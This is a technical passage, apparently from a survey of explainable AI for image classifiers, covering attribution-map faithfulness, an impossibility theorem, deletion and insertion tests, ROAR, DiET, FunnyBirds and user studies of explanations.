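Suppressors would matter less if attribution methods marked informative features more strongly than uninformative ones. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with networks that tell cats from dogs. They trained some networks on photographs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some with the watermark on half of each, and some with no watermark. The watermark is informative about the class only in the first case. Those networks relied on it,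 as their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark no longer correlated with the class.

Five post-hoc methods marked the watermark strongly for all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the watermark's region received, while the network's training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, as Adebayo and colleagues had observed of other maps in 2018.

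This is a problem for anyone who uses such maps to find out whether a network has learned a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the maps are wrong about what the network calculated. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test images had one (an AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermarks probably did affect their scores. A map can correctly show that a watermark changed the score without showing that the network had learned to associate it with dogs.

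### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of attribution methods can fail the behaviour standard completely. The theorem is about methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs:

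$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

$\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs, which may consist of a single black image. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to tell from a feature's attribution which of two ways the model responds to small changes in that feature, for example whether its output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let Spec be the probability of recognising a rising model, taken for the rising model on which the user does worst, and let Sens be the same for falling models. Then

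$$\text{Spec}\le 1-\text{Sens}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing. The proof makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can take a continuous range of values around the current one, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this condition.

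The proof can be illustrated with a single feature $x$ whose value is 5 and whose baseline is 0. Model A computes $x/5$. Model B computes $x/2$ up to $x=4$ and $6-x$ after that. Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x=5$, so any complete method must assign the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising the feature to 5.5 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.5. The attribution depends on the difference from a distant baseline, but the user wants to know how the output changes near $x=5$.

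The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, because the attributions then recover the weights. This excludes the two-pixel model and the last step of a concept bottleneck model with a linear classifier. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which are not complete and correctly describe the effect of very small changes. It doesn't cover B-cos contributions either, because they depend on how the network's layers carry out the calculation and not only on which output goes with which input. B-cos contributions may still fail to predict the effect of a change, as the single B-cos unit with two inputs showed.

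A user can also avoid the problem by changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels that might contain a watermark, about 20,000 runs would find, without false alarms, at least 90% of the cases in which a 5% change moves the output by more than 1%. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so real networks might be easier to interpret than the ones in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on three small image datasets. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the simpler methods, including gradients, all did about as well as guessing. But these tests treated single pixels as features, and people usually ask about something larger, such as a beak.

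### Why this class rather than that one

A baseline is what the actual image is compared with. In a 2019 review of research on how people explain things to each other, the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't name the alternative.

Naming the baseline removes part of the dispute about the background pixel. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature and its baseline value. With a black image as the baseline, the two pixels get attributions of 6 and −5. With the same scene without the signal as the baseline, where both pixels are 5, they get $1\times(6-5)=1$ and $-1\times(5-5)=0$. The background pixel therefore helps explain why the output differs from what a black image would give,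 but not why it differs from what the empty scene would give.

The same reasoning applies to classes. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{\,y^A-y^B}$$

Suppose a classifier chooses between two brown sparrows with these contributions:

| Feature | Species A | Species B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown plumage | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Stripe near the eye | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
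| Logit | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

An attribution map for species A would give the plumage 71% of the score, and a map for species B would look similar. Subtracting B's map from A's shows that the stripe alone makes A about 2.7 times as probable as B. For the same reason, subtracting the average map over all classes made the B-cos maps clearer when the network had used the image's edge to raise every score.

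The association standard also depends on which classes are being contrasted. Brown plumage is related to the class if the alternatives include cardinals, but not if the only alternative is another brown sparrow. With 200 species, each prediction can be contrasted with 199 others. The runner-up is a natural choice, but a birdwatcher may have a different species in mind.

### Degrees of faithfulness

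Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to be verified, and this applies under any of these standards. They add that the tests should not rely on people's judgement of whether an explanation looks right, because people who could see whether it matched the model wouldn't need the explanation.

They also object to the usual verdict of "faithful" or "not faithful", and call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that will likely never be found. An explanation is simpler than the model and so loses information, which means a critic can always find an input for which it differs from the model's reasoning. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input.

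The argument for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree is convincing when an explanation covers the whole path from pixels to class, but less convincing when it covers only one step. ProtoPNet's last step is a weighted sum, and an explanation that shows this sum leaves out nothing about that step, so it is reasonable to call it exact. Degrees of faithfulness are also of limited use to a patient, who needs to know whether the explanation of one particular X-ray is right.

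Faithfulness is a matter of degree, so it needs a measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Sufficiency measures how much the classifier's score falls when only the region marked by the explanation is visible, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when that region is hidden, so higher is better. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a bird a score of 0.90 and could recognise the bird from either its head or its wing.

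| Marked region | Score, region only | Score, region hidden | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Half of the head and half of the wing | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The head scores higher on sufficiency, and the mixed region scores higher on comprehensiveness. Neither criterion is wrong, because "the head is enough" and "the model depends on these parts" are different claims, and a coloured region could mean either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. Someone has to specify what the explanation claims, which comparisons test that claim and how to combine the results, and justify these choices by how the explanation will be used.

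Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. The law requires the notice to state the main reasons for the rejection, partly to help people improve their applications. They examine a bank's procedure that compares each applicant with an approved applicant, which fits the question a rejected applicant is likely to ask.

### Proposals to change the aim

Other papers from 2026 also argue that an explanation's purpose should come first. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. It classified 77% as proposing new methods and 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. These figures are rough, because only 25 of the model's answers were checked, and it agreed with human readers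 on 88% of those. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, consider faithfulness necessary for most purposes but not sufficient, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to act on.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and propose to stop giving end users post-hoc explanations of complex models. They argue that accurate explanations are too complicated for these users, and that making them simple enough to understand leaves out or distorts too much. They want experts to test and certify a system's outputs instead, and compare this with how doctors have used the painkiller acetaminophen for decades without fully understanding how it works. Their proposal explicitly excludes models that are interpretable by design.

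Testing is necessary, but it finds only the errors that the test cases can reveal. The husky classifier would pass the test if the experts' photographs also showed every wolf in snow and every husky on grass. If an explanation marked the snow, the experts would know to add photographs of huskies in snow and wolves without it.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, keep the aim and try to define it precisely. They call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if it meets five conditions:

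1. The quantities in the explanation are part of the calculation.
2. They predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it, within a stated tolerance.
3. The changes are of a kind that the training prepared the model for.
4. The descriptions people read fit what the quantities encode.
5. The quantities account for a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The definition combines the computation and behaviour standards and adds a requirement about names. It comes from a company that builds language models, but it also works well for sorting the failures of image classifiers. The B-cos unit with two inputs fails the second condition unless the tolerance is at least 1.2. A concept bottleneck model with leakage can meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth, because its "red wing" concept also encodes the species.

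The definition does not include the association standard. With suitable training, the two-pixel model could meet all five conditions, and "background brightness" could be an accurate name for its second input. Someone who wants to know whether background brightness is associated with the class still has to look at the data.

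## Testing explanations by changing the image

Covering pixels should lower a classifier's score only when the classifier relies on them. Several tests of attribution maps use this idea. Most need only the model's outputs, but their results depend heavily on what replaces the covered pixels.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test ranks all pixels by the importance that a map gives them and removes them in that order, starting with the most important. After each step, the software records the model's score for the class it originally predicted. Plotting the score against the share of pixels removed gives a curve, and the area under the curve is the map's result. A small area is good, because it means that the score fell early. With $n$ equal steps and scores $s_0,\ldots,s_n$, the area is

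$$A=\frac1n\Big(\frac{s_0}{2}+s_1+\cdots+s_{n-1}+\frac{s_n}{2}\Big)$$

Suppose the software removes a quarter of the pixels at a time and the score goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The area is $(0.45+0.5+0.2+0.1+0)/4=0.3125$. If the scores for another map of the same photograph are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, its area is 0.5375, so that map is worse at finding the pixels that matter.

The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels, again starting with the most important. Here a larger area under the curve is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes the usual convention, which fills the missing pixels with zeros for deletion and with a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

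A map can do well on one test and badly on the other. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) compared eleven existing methods on a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion area (0.039) and the worst insertion area (0.098), while Grad-CAM scored 0.102 and 0.453. This is probably because Integrated Gradients ranks scattered pixels highly. Removing them covers the photograph in specks that disrupt the network's classification, but restoring them to an empty image doesn't produce a recognisable shape.

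Both tests also assume that a single ranking of pixels can be best at every step. Møller and colleagues state that this requires the best set of $n$ pixels to always be contained in the best set of $n+1$. The condition fails if, for example, a bird's beak is the most informative single region but its wing and tail together are the most informative pair.

### What to put in place of a pixel

The main fault of these tests is that a partly covered photograph is unlike anything the model saw in training. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels. Painting the sky a uniform colour may change the prediction drastically, even though the sky never mattered. The test then wrongly counts the sky as important, when the paint caused the change.

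Every replacement also depends on an assumption about what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods themselves depend on such choices, and that researchers should report those choices along with the map.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement affects the deletion test. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant) and ran the test with four replacements. "Black" and "white" were values far outside the range of real scans. The third was the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, removes a patch from the transformer's calculation, much as iFAM does, instead of painting over it. The table gives deletion areas, so lower is better.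 Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

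Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first with black patches, Grad-CAM ranks first with white patches or the darkest value, and the two tie with attention masking. Their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the changes in ranking could be due to chance. A more informative result is that, with black patches, no map scores much differently from a random order. Black patches quickly destroy the network's confidence even when placed at random, so their order hardly matters. Grad-CAM beats the random order by 0.176 with attention masking, but by only 0.008 with black patches.

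HiResCAM does worse than Grad-CAM throughout. Draelos and Carin's proof that it is exact doesn't cover a transformer like this one.

Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled replacement, but it works only for networks that use attention. Their classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the methods might rank differently with a more accurate one.

They also compared maps made for a specific class with maps that show what the network attends to in general. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, and using the size of the gradients regardless of sign, worsened its deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475. Some of the apparent advantage of class-specific maps may therefore come from being made for the class that the test measures.

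### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", addresses the problem that the model has never seen covered images by training a new model on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They remove from the dataset's images the pixels that a map ranks highest, train a new network on what is left and measure how far its accuracy falls. Bhalla and colleagues report that most gradient-based maps did no better than random ones when tested with ROAR.

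ROAR avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images by training a new network on the altered ones. It therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the images, whereas the original test concerns one trained network. Suppose a network recognises a species only by its head, although the wing would do just as well. A faithful map marks the head. Once the heads are removed, a new network learns to use the wing and is just as accurate, so the faithful map scores poorly. The new network may also learn to infer the class from the outline of the removed region, as predictors can with a selector's mask.

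### Training the model to tolerate erasure

DiET (Distractor Erasure Tuning), the method of Bhalla and colleagues, keeps the trained network but adjusts it until covering irrelevant regions no longer disturbs it. Let $m$ be a mask with a 1 for each visible pixel, and let $q$ be a uniform colour close to the dataset's average. The covered image is $x_m=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot q$. If $f_b$ is the original network and $f_v$ the adjusted one, DiET alternates between two losses:

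$$L_{\text{mask}}=\lVert m\rVert_1+\lambda_1\lVert f_v(x)-f_v(x_m)\rVert_1$$

$$L_{\text{net}}=\lVert f_v(x)-f_v(x_m)\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert f_b(x)-f_v(x)\rVert_1$$

Lowering $L_{\text{mask}}$ shrinks the visible region as far as the network's output allows. Lowering $L_{\text{net}}$ makes the network give the same output for the covered and the full image, while keeping the network close to the original. The process starts with every pixel visible and covers more of the image in each round.

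Bhalla and colleagues added a barely visible patch of noise to every normal chest X-ray in a pneumonia dataset. When they put the patches on the pneumonia images instead, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which showed that it relied completely on the patch. They scored each explanation map by dividing the area it shared with the patch by the total area the two covered. DiET scored 0.82, compared with 0.53 for the best existing method and zero for Grad-CAM. DiET's lead was smaller on handwritten digits with distracting backgrounds (0.46 against 0.39).

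The adjusted network gave the same answer as the original for at least 99.5% of the test images in each of the three datasets. But this doesn't show that both networks use the same features, so DiET's masks are weaker evidence about the original network than about the adjusted one. DiET also fits the masks and the network to each other, which could in principle let the shape of a mask encode the class. The masks' overlap with the planted noise patch suggests this didn't happen on the X-rays.

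A feature that carries no information about the class by itself can still help to predict it when combined with other features, as the background pixel that reveals only the lighting does. Bhalla and colleagues argue otherwise in part of their reasoning for DiET, but their formal definition avoids the mistake. It requires the visible pixels together to predict the class as well as the whole image does, so both pixels would stay visible.

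### Reaching the score by another pathway

A high insertion score shows that the top-ranked pixels are enough to restore the prediction. Zhang and McMillan tested whether these pixels do so through the same features that the network had used on the original photograph. They built maps solely to get a high insertion score. For each photograph, an optimiser chose nested masks that kept between 10% and 90% of the image, adjusting each to raise the logit of the predicted class. The map was the average of these masks.

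To trace the prediction inside the network, they took the complete photograph and switched off channels in the last block of features one at a time, always choosing the channel whose loss hurt the prediction most. They stopped when the probability had fallen below half its original value. With $S$ as the set of channels they had switched off, they ran the insertion test again without those channels and computed

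$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion area without the channels in }S}{\text{insertion area with all channels}}$$

A low $\rho$ means the insertion score depends on the features behind the original prediction. A high $\rho$ means the masked images reach the same class through other features, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. The table shows averages over 3,000 ImageNet photographs for each network. RISE is a post-hoc method that covers many random regions of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to masks that left the class score high.

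| Map | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | $\rho$, VGG-16 | $\rho$, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.563 | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 0.822 |
| Optimised, strict limits | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.360 | 0.422 |
| Optimised, looser limits | 0.566 | 0.626 | 0.423 | 0.458 |

The optimised maps had by far the best insertion scores, but about 80% of each score remained after the channels that supported the original prediction were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels left the scores of all methods almost unchanged, so the supporting channels did matter more than random ones. When the researchers gave the optimiser an all-black image, it still got VGG-16 to predict the requested class in 94.7% of cases and ResNet-50 in 97.1%. Since a black image shows no object, the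 masking itself must have created patterns that the networks recognised.

The deletion test would have given some warning, because the optimised maps had the worst deletion areas of any maps on both networks (0.185 and 0.207).

The last two rows of the table show two versions of a remedy called ClipGrad. During optimisation, the stricter version blocks any adjustment that would push the network's internal values further from those for the original photograph. The looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on that photograph. Both versions lost part of the gain in insertion, but they brought $\rho$ back to about the level of existing methods and reduced the successes with black images to 0.1% on both networks.

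This is strong evidence that a high insertion score can be misleading, but $\rho$ is not a complete test of faithfulness either. Zhang and McMillan point out that every masked image changes the network's internal values somewhat, and no threshold marks how much change is too much. Switching channels off can also put the network in an unnatural state. On a vision transformer, where they removed patches instead of channels, $\rho$ did not separate the optimised maps (0.453) from two established methods (0.467 and 0.462). The test with black images still separated them, at 99.5% against 0.1% with strict limits.

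Møller and colleagues argue that if the area under the curve measures what people want from a map, one should maximise it directly. They train a second network to rank the pixels and leave the classifier unchanged. Their maps also pass the randomisation test, but this doesn't rule out rerouting, because a rerouted prediction also depends on the learned weights.

### FunnyBirds

Nobody can cleanly remove a bird's wing from a photograph, and blurring it, as in the audit of concept models on CUB, leaves a smudge. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by using computer-generated birds. Each bird has a plain body and five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. The dataset uses 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. It contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting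 and background objects.

The software can draw the same scene without the beak, so removing a part leaves no hole in the image. The models are also trained on such images. In half of the training set, the software removes a random number of parts, from none to all five, and the target assigns equal probability to every species that fits the remaining parts. An image of a bird without a beak therefore resembles the training data, unlike a photograph with a grey square.

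To compare different kinds of explanation, Hesse and colleagues convert each one into an importance for every part and a list of the parts that count as important. For an attribution map, the importance of a wing, for example, is the sum of the values on the wing. For a prototype network, the wing's importance comes from the boxes that cover it, weighted by their similarity scores and class weights. They then compute three scores between 0 and 1.

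Completeness combines four checks. The listed parts should be enough to identify the species, the prediction should stay the same if only those parts remain, and it should change if they are removed. An explanation could do well on these three checks by listing everything, so the fourth penalizes listing parts or background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%.

Correctness measures how closely an explanation's ranking of parts by importance matches their ranking by how much the logit falls when each part is removed. Suppose an explanation ranks the parts as beak, wings, tail, eyes, feet, while the actual falls in the logit rank them as wings, beak, tail, feet, eyes. The rank correlation $r$ is 0.8, and the score is $(1+r)/2=0.9$. If the two rankings are uncorrelated, $r=0$ and the score is 0.5.

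Contrastivity uses two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird in the image. The explanation for each species should give more weight to the pair it shares with the bird. Guessing would again score about 0.5.

The table shows 9 of the 24 combinations that Hesse and colleagues tested. The relevance method in the last row traces the score backwards through a transformer's layers.

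| Model and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, built-in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, built-in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ProtoPNet, built-in | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| VGG-16, Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
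| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Vision transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Vision transformer, relevance method | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

BagNet ranks first, but built-in explanations as a group have no clear advantage. The B-cos network's mean is only 0.01 above that of Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50, a difference that could easily come from the training run. The B-cos network is clearly better on correctness and worse on contrastivity. It also depended more on the background, since 13% of the background objects lowered the logit by at least 5% when removed.

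The correctness scores are less impressive than they look, because BagNet's 0.76 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.52, and the B-cos network's 0.69 to one of 0.38. ProtoPNet's 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so removing the parts it presented as most important tended to matter least.

Some of the low scores may reflect a flaw in the test. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time works well if the model processes each part separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify the species, removing just one changes little, so both appear unimportant. BagNet may do well partly because it adds up separate patches, which brings it closest to meeting the test's assumption.

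Another check used bird parts to test whether ProtoPNet's comparisons made sense. Of 1,000 patches that the network marked in test images, only 510 touched the same part of the bird as the matching prototype. In 26.3% of cases the patch touched no part, and in 18.5% it touched four or five. A patch that covers nearly the whole bird will usually share a part with the prototype by chance, so even the figure of 510 may overstate how often the comparisons made sense. But the check tested only the boxes that the software draws, which can be in the wrong place.

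The artificial birds are much simpler than real ones. Hesse and colleagues found that adding textured parts and real backgrounds hardly changed the results, because the networks learned to ignore them. They still recommend testing on natural photographs as well.

### Model size and annotated regions

Another kind of test leaves the image unchanged and compares the map with a region that a person has outlined. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used this test to see whether larger networks get better maps. They trained eleven networks on photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays, then applied five post-hoc methods to them, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

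The largest network was significantly better in only 11 of 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes from the same family. In another 31, the differences were significant but a smaller network did at least as well as the largest, and in the other 48 there was no significant difference. Most of the significant differences were small.

One of their two measures is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the outlined region, counting as many pixels as the region contains. A random map would score, on average, the percentage of the image that the region covers, which was 29.7% for the pets. The real maps scored between 29% and 46%, so some were no better than chance. For X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the outlined regions cover 1.4% of the image, no map scored above 3.3%.

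These low scores could be the fault of the maps or the networks. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by something outside the outlined region, even a faithful map will score badly. The study therefore doesn't show how faithful the maps are, but it also doesn't support the hope that larger networks will produce more sensible-looking maps.

### Comparing maps and comparing models

Deletion and insertion areas can rank several maps of one model if every map is tested with the same replacement and the ranking holds for at least one other replacement. They are unsuitable for comparing models. If a less confident model had the same map but exactly half the score at every step of the worked example, its area would be about 0.156 instead of 0.3125. Dividing by the starting score would correct for this, but not for differences in how models react to the replacement.

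In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) show how large such differences can be. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers and paired each with an explanation method suited to its design. Attention Rollout, for instance, multiplies a transformer's attention weights across its layers. The table gives deletion areas.

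| Network and its own method | Own map, zeros | Own map, blur | RISE map, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

When the deletion test fills the covered regions with zeros, the vision transformer seems to have by far the best explanations. With blur instead, it drops to third place and the ResNet moves from third to first. When Jia and colleagues used RISE for every network, most of the gap disappeared, so the gap had come mainly from the explanation maps rather than the networks. RISE isn't a neutral choice, since it covers regions much as the deletion test does. On photographs of industrial products, it did worse than the networks' own methods for three of the four networks.

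The measure $\rho$ is also best used to compare maps of a single model, because the channels it removes differ between networks. ROAR compares maps by the information they remove from a dataset, and it reveals little about any one trained model. Overlap with outlined regions and the grid pointing test can be used to compare models, but both measure where the evidence appears to be and can penalise a faithful map.

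FunnyBirds is the best suited to comparing different models. All of its models were trained on images with missing parts, and its correctness score compares each explanation with how removing parts affects the model being explained. But the score depends on both the model and the explanation method. Integrated Gradients' mean score ranged only from 0.81 to 0.85 across the three ordinary networks, whereas Grad-CAM's fell from 0.86 on VGG-16 to 0.66 on the vision transformer. BagNet's lead of 0.21 over Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 can therefore help someone choose a complete system, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that lead comes from BagNet's explanation being built in.

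## What people can do with the explanations

FunnyBirds measures how well an explanation matches the effect of removing a bird's parts, but not whether people can use the explanation. Studies with people can measure whether participants like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the model's output, and whether they make better decisions with it. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the others. For example, a doctor may find a heat map convincing but be unable to predict the classifier's output for the next scan, and diagnose no better than before.

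Whether people like an explanation is the easiest thing to measure. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated ProtoPNet's explanations of breast masses from 1 to 5. She gave low scores to explanations that marked irrelevant regions or missed regions she would look at herself. She found the explanations convincing for 89% of the masses that the network classified as malignant, but for only half of those it classified as benign. These ratings, like those in FaCT's user study, measure only plausibility.

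### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. They recruited 950 people online, 50 for each of 19 studies, and compared Grad-CAM on an ordinary network with BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Most of the studies used birds from CUB. The interface hid the names of the species, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

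In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four species and picked the correct species, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Task on CUB | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
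| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the right species, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the right species, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

With every kind of explanation, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Participants using Grad-CAM did best in the distinction task when the network was right, but only about as well as guessing when it was wrong.

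BagNet's results are the most surprising, because it always predicts the class with the highest total evidence, so a person only has to pick the map with the most red and least blue to find its prediction. Participants identified 50.4% of the correct predictions and 30.0% of the wrong ones. BagNet adds up the evidence exactly, but people can't do this by eye when the maps for the leading classes look alike.

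Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. The correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06 for ProtoTree, and there was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet. Hoffmann and colleagues had used constructed examples to show that the network and a person can disagree about similarity, and these ratings suggest that they often do. ProtoTree's users answered 86.5% of the practice questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood how such a tree works.

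A fair objection is that participants never saw the full explanations, which had proved overwhelming in pilot studies. ProtoTree's users made only the last two decisions in the tree, and ProtoPNet's users saw no similarity scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises hiding the scores because it departs from the way the networks classify. The scores do matter in ProtoPNet, where two species can match the same head with very different strengths. But showing them all would have made the explanations harder to read, so it isn't clear that participants would have done better.

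Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used explanations to teach people how a classifier behaves, then took the explanations away. Participants saw photographs with the classifier's answers. Some also saw an attribution map for each photograph, and a control group saw maps computed from the photograph alone, without the classifier. After every five examples, participants predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without maps. The usefulness of a method after $K$ examples is

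$$\text{Utility}_K=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without them})}$$

Taking the maps away matters because a map could reveal the answer, much as the position of a mask can encode the class. People who only decoded the map would learn nothing they could apply to a new photograph.

The study tested six post-hoc methods on three tasks. It recruited 1,150 people and analysed responses from about 240 per task. The first classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. Without maps, participants predicted its answers correctly 56%, 66% and 63% of the time in the three test rounds. With Grad-CAM they reached 78%, 86% and 84%, an overall utility of 1.34. The second classifier separated leaves of two plant families that can't be told apart by shape. The plain gradient map was among the best methods for this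 task, with a utility of 1.13, although it had hardly helped with the huskies. The third task used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confuses, and none of the methods helped.

Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps fail when a person needs to know which feature the classifier used, not just where it was in the image, as with Rudin's maps of the husky and the flute. The fox task, where the maps failed, supports this because the regions marked for the two classes looked most alike there. But the study had only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could also explain the failure. The study doesn't show whether prototypes or concepts would have supplied the missing information.

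It also compared usefulness with scores on the deletion test. Methods with better scores were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less useful. The deletion test is a poor measure of faithfulness, so this result doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant to users.

### Which networks have understandable features

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* compares six vision transformers using the same method of explanation for each. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large general collections of images: DINOv2, DINOv3, and the image-text models CLIP and SigLIP. None of the six has a built-in explanation, as BagNet and ProtoPNet do, so the study tests the features of ordinary models.

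The researchers first looked for a flaw in the multiple-choice test that earlier studies had used. In that test, participants see photographs that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strong examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could still use the weak examples to rule out an answer. For example, if the weak examples all show corn, the new photograph without corn is probably correct.

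The inflated baseline can reverse a ranking. An earlier study reported scores of 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer, but the ResNet is 23 points above its own chance baseline and the transformer is about 26 points above its own.

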